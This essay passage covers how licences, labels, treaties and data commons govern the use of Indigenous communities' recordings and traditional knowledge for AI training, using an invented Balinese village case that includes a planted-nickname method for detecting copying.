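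The labels are not licences, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. A program that gathers audio files from the web can fail to collect their labels. Even a developer who reads the labels may find some of them hard to follow. A developer can easily leave a non-commercial recording out of a commercial model, but a model trained on a story meant to be told only in one season may repeat it in any month.

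### Licences that treat users differently

A standard open licence gives everyone the same permission in advance. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collects speech recordings to build language technology, instead uses its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under this licence, Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people they came from, outsiders have to ask before using them, and benefits should return to those people. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, quotes the licence's creators, who believe that by simply making their data open "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

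Asking permission gives the guardian a veto, but the guardian also has to answer every request. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, avoids most of this work by setting the terms in advance, with different terms for different users. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, who designed it with colleagues, wanted to keep the simplicity of open licences while correcting their inequity. CIPIT's *NOODL*, a summary by a Kenyan research centre that helped to draft the licence, gives these main terms:

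- Users in developing countries may use, change and share the data freely, but must pass them on under the same licence and keep them within developing countries.
- Users elsewhere must provide royalties or other benefits to the African creators of the dataset when they use or change the data.
- All users must credit the contributors, add no further restrictions and respect the rights of local communities.

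Researchers launched the NOODL licence in Dakar in September 2024, and Maseno University in Kenya became the first to use it, in 2025, for Dholuo-language data. In April 2026, Tarkowski still described it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned this assessment, and two Mozilla projects had supported the licence, so the source is sympathetic to NOODL, but it openly acknowledges that the licence has had little testing.

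The geographical rule is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to who can afford to pay. A large Indian software company would presumably get the data free, while a small charity in Portugal would owe something in return. A Kenyan student who stores files with an American cloud service could also break the rule on keeping data within developing countries.

### Two treaties written for plants and patents

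Unlike licences, which bind mainly the people who accept them, treaties can oblige governments to change their laws. The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity, has been in force since 2014 and has more than 140 parties, including Indonesia but not the United States. Parties must take measures to ensure that people who use genetic resources, or traditional knowledge associated with them, have the consent of the communities concerned and share the benefits on agreed terms. The extent of this duty depends partly on each country's own law.

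The protocol defines the use of genetic resources as research and development on their genetic or biochemical composition. A laboratory that extracts a compound from a root on a healer's advice clearly fits this definition, but a company that trains a chatbot on a recording of the healer does no research on the root itself. The protocol also covers knowledge associated with genetic resources, so a national law could apply to the chatbot, but the protocol does not mention training models.

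The other treaty, which members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted in May 2024, will require patent applicants to disclose the origin of any genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge on which their inventions are based. It needs 15 parties to enter into force, according to JD Supra, and had not reached that number when Peru ratified it on 8 July 2026 (WIPO, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*, lists Uganda, which ratified in July 2025, and Albania, which joined in March 2026.

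Even once it is in force, the treaty will only require patent applicants to disclose the source, not to get a community's consent or share money with it. A country may not cancel a patent only because the applicant failed to disclose the source, unless the applicant intended fraud. The treaty does not cover training a model, because training does not involve a patent application.

A model could also make the duty to disclose harder to apply. Suppose a drug company uses a model to look for plants that might dissolve kidney stones, and one plant appears in the output because a healer's recording was in the training data. The company may not know that the information came from a healer. The treaty allows an applicant who does not know the source to declare this, so the patent might never mention the healer's community.

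### Two requests for one village's recordings

An invented case shows how differently these instruments work. A village in Bali has 40 hours of recordings in which six healers explain how they use 80 plants. An Indonesian university asks to put the recordings in a searchable archive, and an American company wants to train a health chatbot on them.

| Instrument | The university's archive | The company's chatbot |
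|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Acceptable if the village agrees to the purpose, shares in the benefits and keeps control | The same conditions, and the village may refuse |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Tell the university which recordings need special care | Ask for non-commercial use, with no penalty for ignoring the request |
| A licence like Te Hiku's | Needs permission, which the village can limit to the archive | Needs permission, which the village can refuse |
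| A licence like NOODL | Allowed free, on conditions | Allowed in return for royalties or other benefits |
| Nagoya Protocol | May apply if the university also studies the plants' genes or compounds | Probably does not apply to training alone |
| WIPO treaty, once in force | Applies only to a patent application | Applies only to a patent application |

The two licences differ most in whether the village can refuse the company. Under Te Hiku's model it can, but NOODL lets any company that accepts the terms use the data. NOODL is therefore unsuitable for the recordings if the village objects to the chatbot itself, and not only to being unpaid.

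Neither licence determines who can decide for the village. Five healers might agree to the archive while the sixth objects, or a family might regard one remedy as its own. A practitioner in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* said of data collection on platforms, "You cannot get individual consent for every single person." In a village, researchers can ask all six healers and leave out the recordings of anyone who refuses. But a healer who agrees may be describing a remedy that everyone in the village knows, so the village needs its own way of making decisions about shared knowledge.

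The company may also find it easiest to get the recordings through the university. If the archive is public, a web-crawling program can copy it without permission. The village should therefore negotiate access with the university as carefully as it would with the company. For example, the village could allow people to search the archive only at the university, or require the university to refuse bulk downloads and requests to train models on the recordings.

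#### Enforcement after training

If the company trains its chatbot on the recordings anyway, the village has to find out before it can respond. This is difficult because companies rarely publish complete lists of their training data. A correct answer from the chatbot about sugar palm roots is weak evidence, since the information could have come from a botanist's article.

One trick, which mapmakers have long used against copyists, is to plant a few harmless inventions. If the village adds made-up nicknames for eight plants, and a model that had never seen them would guess each one correctly one time in ten, the chance that it would get at least four right is

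Σ C(8, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 8,

or about 0.5%. A model that got four right would be good evidence of copying. A model that got none right might still have used the recordings, since models do not memorise everything they are trained on. The inventions would also have to be truly harmless, and the village would need a private list of them so that its own grandchildren did not learn them as facts.

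The village then needs a legal claim. If the company signed a contract and broke it, that may be enough. If the company took the files from a public website, the village would probably have to rely on copyright, which protects a recording but not the fact that a root treats kidney stones. Copyright also has exceptions. In the European Union, a research organisation with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining even if a contract forbids this, and other users may do so unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Keeping the recordings off the public internet therefore protects the village better than publishing them with a strict licence.

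A court that sided with the village could order the company to pay or to delete its copies of the recordings. Deleting the files would not remove what the model has learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recordings, which would be very expensive for a large model even if they were only a tiny part of its training data. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photographs, after accusing the company of misleading those users. That case depended on American consumer law, and a Balinese village whose recordings a stranger had copied would have a harder time bringing a similar one.

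*Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection* (2026) proposes a marketplace where farmers record their work, set a price for the data and choose which companies may buy it. The proposal responds to companies that want free data to build machines that replace farm workers. The record of what each farmer supplied could support a complaint against someone who filmed the farm, or trained a model on the footage, without consent. Farmers could also refuse to sell, but one farmer's refusal would achieve little if the neighbours sold similar data.

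### UNESCO's conclusions on data commons

Data commons let communities bargain together. Contributors govern the commons jointly and set the conditions on which others may use the data. UNESCO published conclusions on data commons on 21 October 2026, after a meeting in New York the previous month with Microsoft, the research organisation The GovLab and Indigenous leaders. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that participants called for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of designing AI systems, rather than only having their languages included. They also wanted sustained funding, training and relationships for Indigenous-led projects.

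UNESCO's conclusions are not binding. The practical follow-up is an incubator that offers six months of online training and mentoring to five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. The GovLab, Microsoft and UNESCO launched it, according to The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*. AIthropology Lab points out that a technology company helped to convene a discussion about the terms on which technology companies may use communities' data. Microsoft can supply money and skills that the communities lack, but if their commons depended on Microsoft, they might find it awkward to refuse the company.

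The Balinese village could join a commons with other villages and agree on one set of terms. A company could do without one village's 40 hours of recordings much more easily than a whole island's. But under joint rules, each village would give up some of the control that data sovereignty is supposed to provide. If most villages voted to sell, the village with the strictest customs would need a right to withhold its recordings.

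### Open data, restriction and refusal

The best argument for open data is that every condition on sharing takes time to meet. If 200 villages each had a small plant dataset and expected ten hours of discussion before sharing it, a student who wanted to combine them would need 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A large company could hire people to do it. Restrictions meant to limit powerful users can therefore exclude people with fewer resources. Open data are also easier to check for mistakes and to preserve in several places, and they can help block false patents, as India's database of traditional medicine does.

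Tarkowski answers that equal permission does not give people equal opportunities. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may both download an African language dataset, but the company has the computers, money and staff to turn it into a product first, and may take over the market before a local product is ready. Tarkowski builds on this argument to defend some friction in sharing. The argument is convincing for datasets that a company could quickly turn into a product, such as recordings for speech recognition. It is weaker for a list of trees in a village forest, which may have no commercial use and could help a neighbouring village a good deal.

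How much a community gains by restricting its data also depends on whether a company could get the same information elsewhere. A company building a general chatbot has little need for one village's remedies, so the village cannot expect much money for them. The village's terms are more likely to be met by a company that wants to sell an app for Balinese healers, because it has few other sources. The village would have less bargaining power if a botanist had already published the same remedies.

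A community may refuse to share data because it fears poachers or believes that only certain people should know a ritual. Others object to the models themselves. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai‘i, notes that the energy and water AI systems use can add to pressures that Indigenous communities already face. Better pay would not meet any of these objections, so a consent process that discusses only payment and credit leaves out the people who hold them.

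If the village refuses, its plants may stay missing from the models, and its young people may get worse answers from a health chatbot than people elsewhere do. But refusing leaves the village free to publish later, and publication is usually permanent. The village could let the university use a few of the recordings under contract, then look in five years at what the university had done with them and decide again about the rest.
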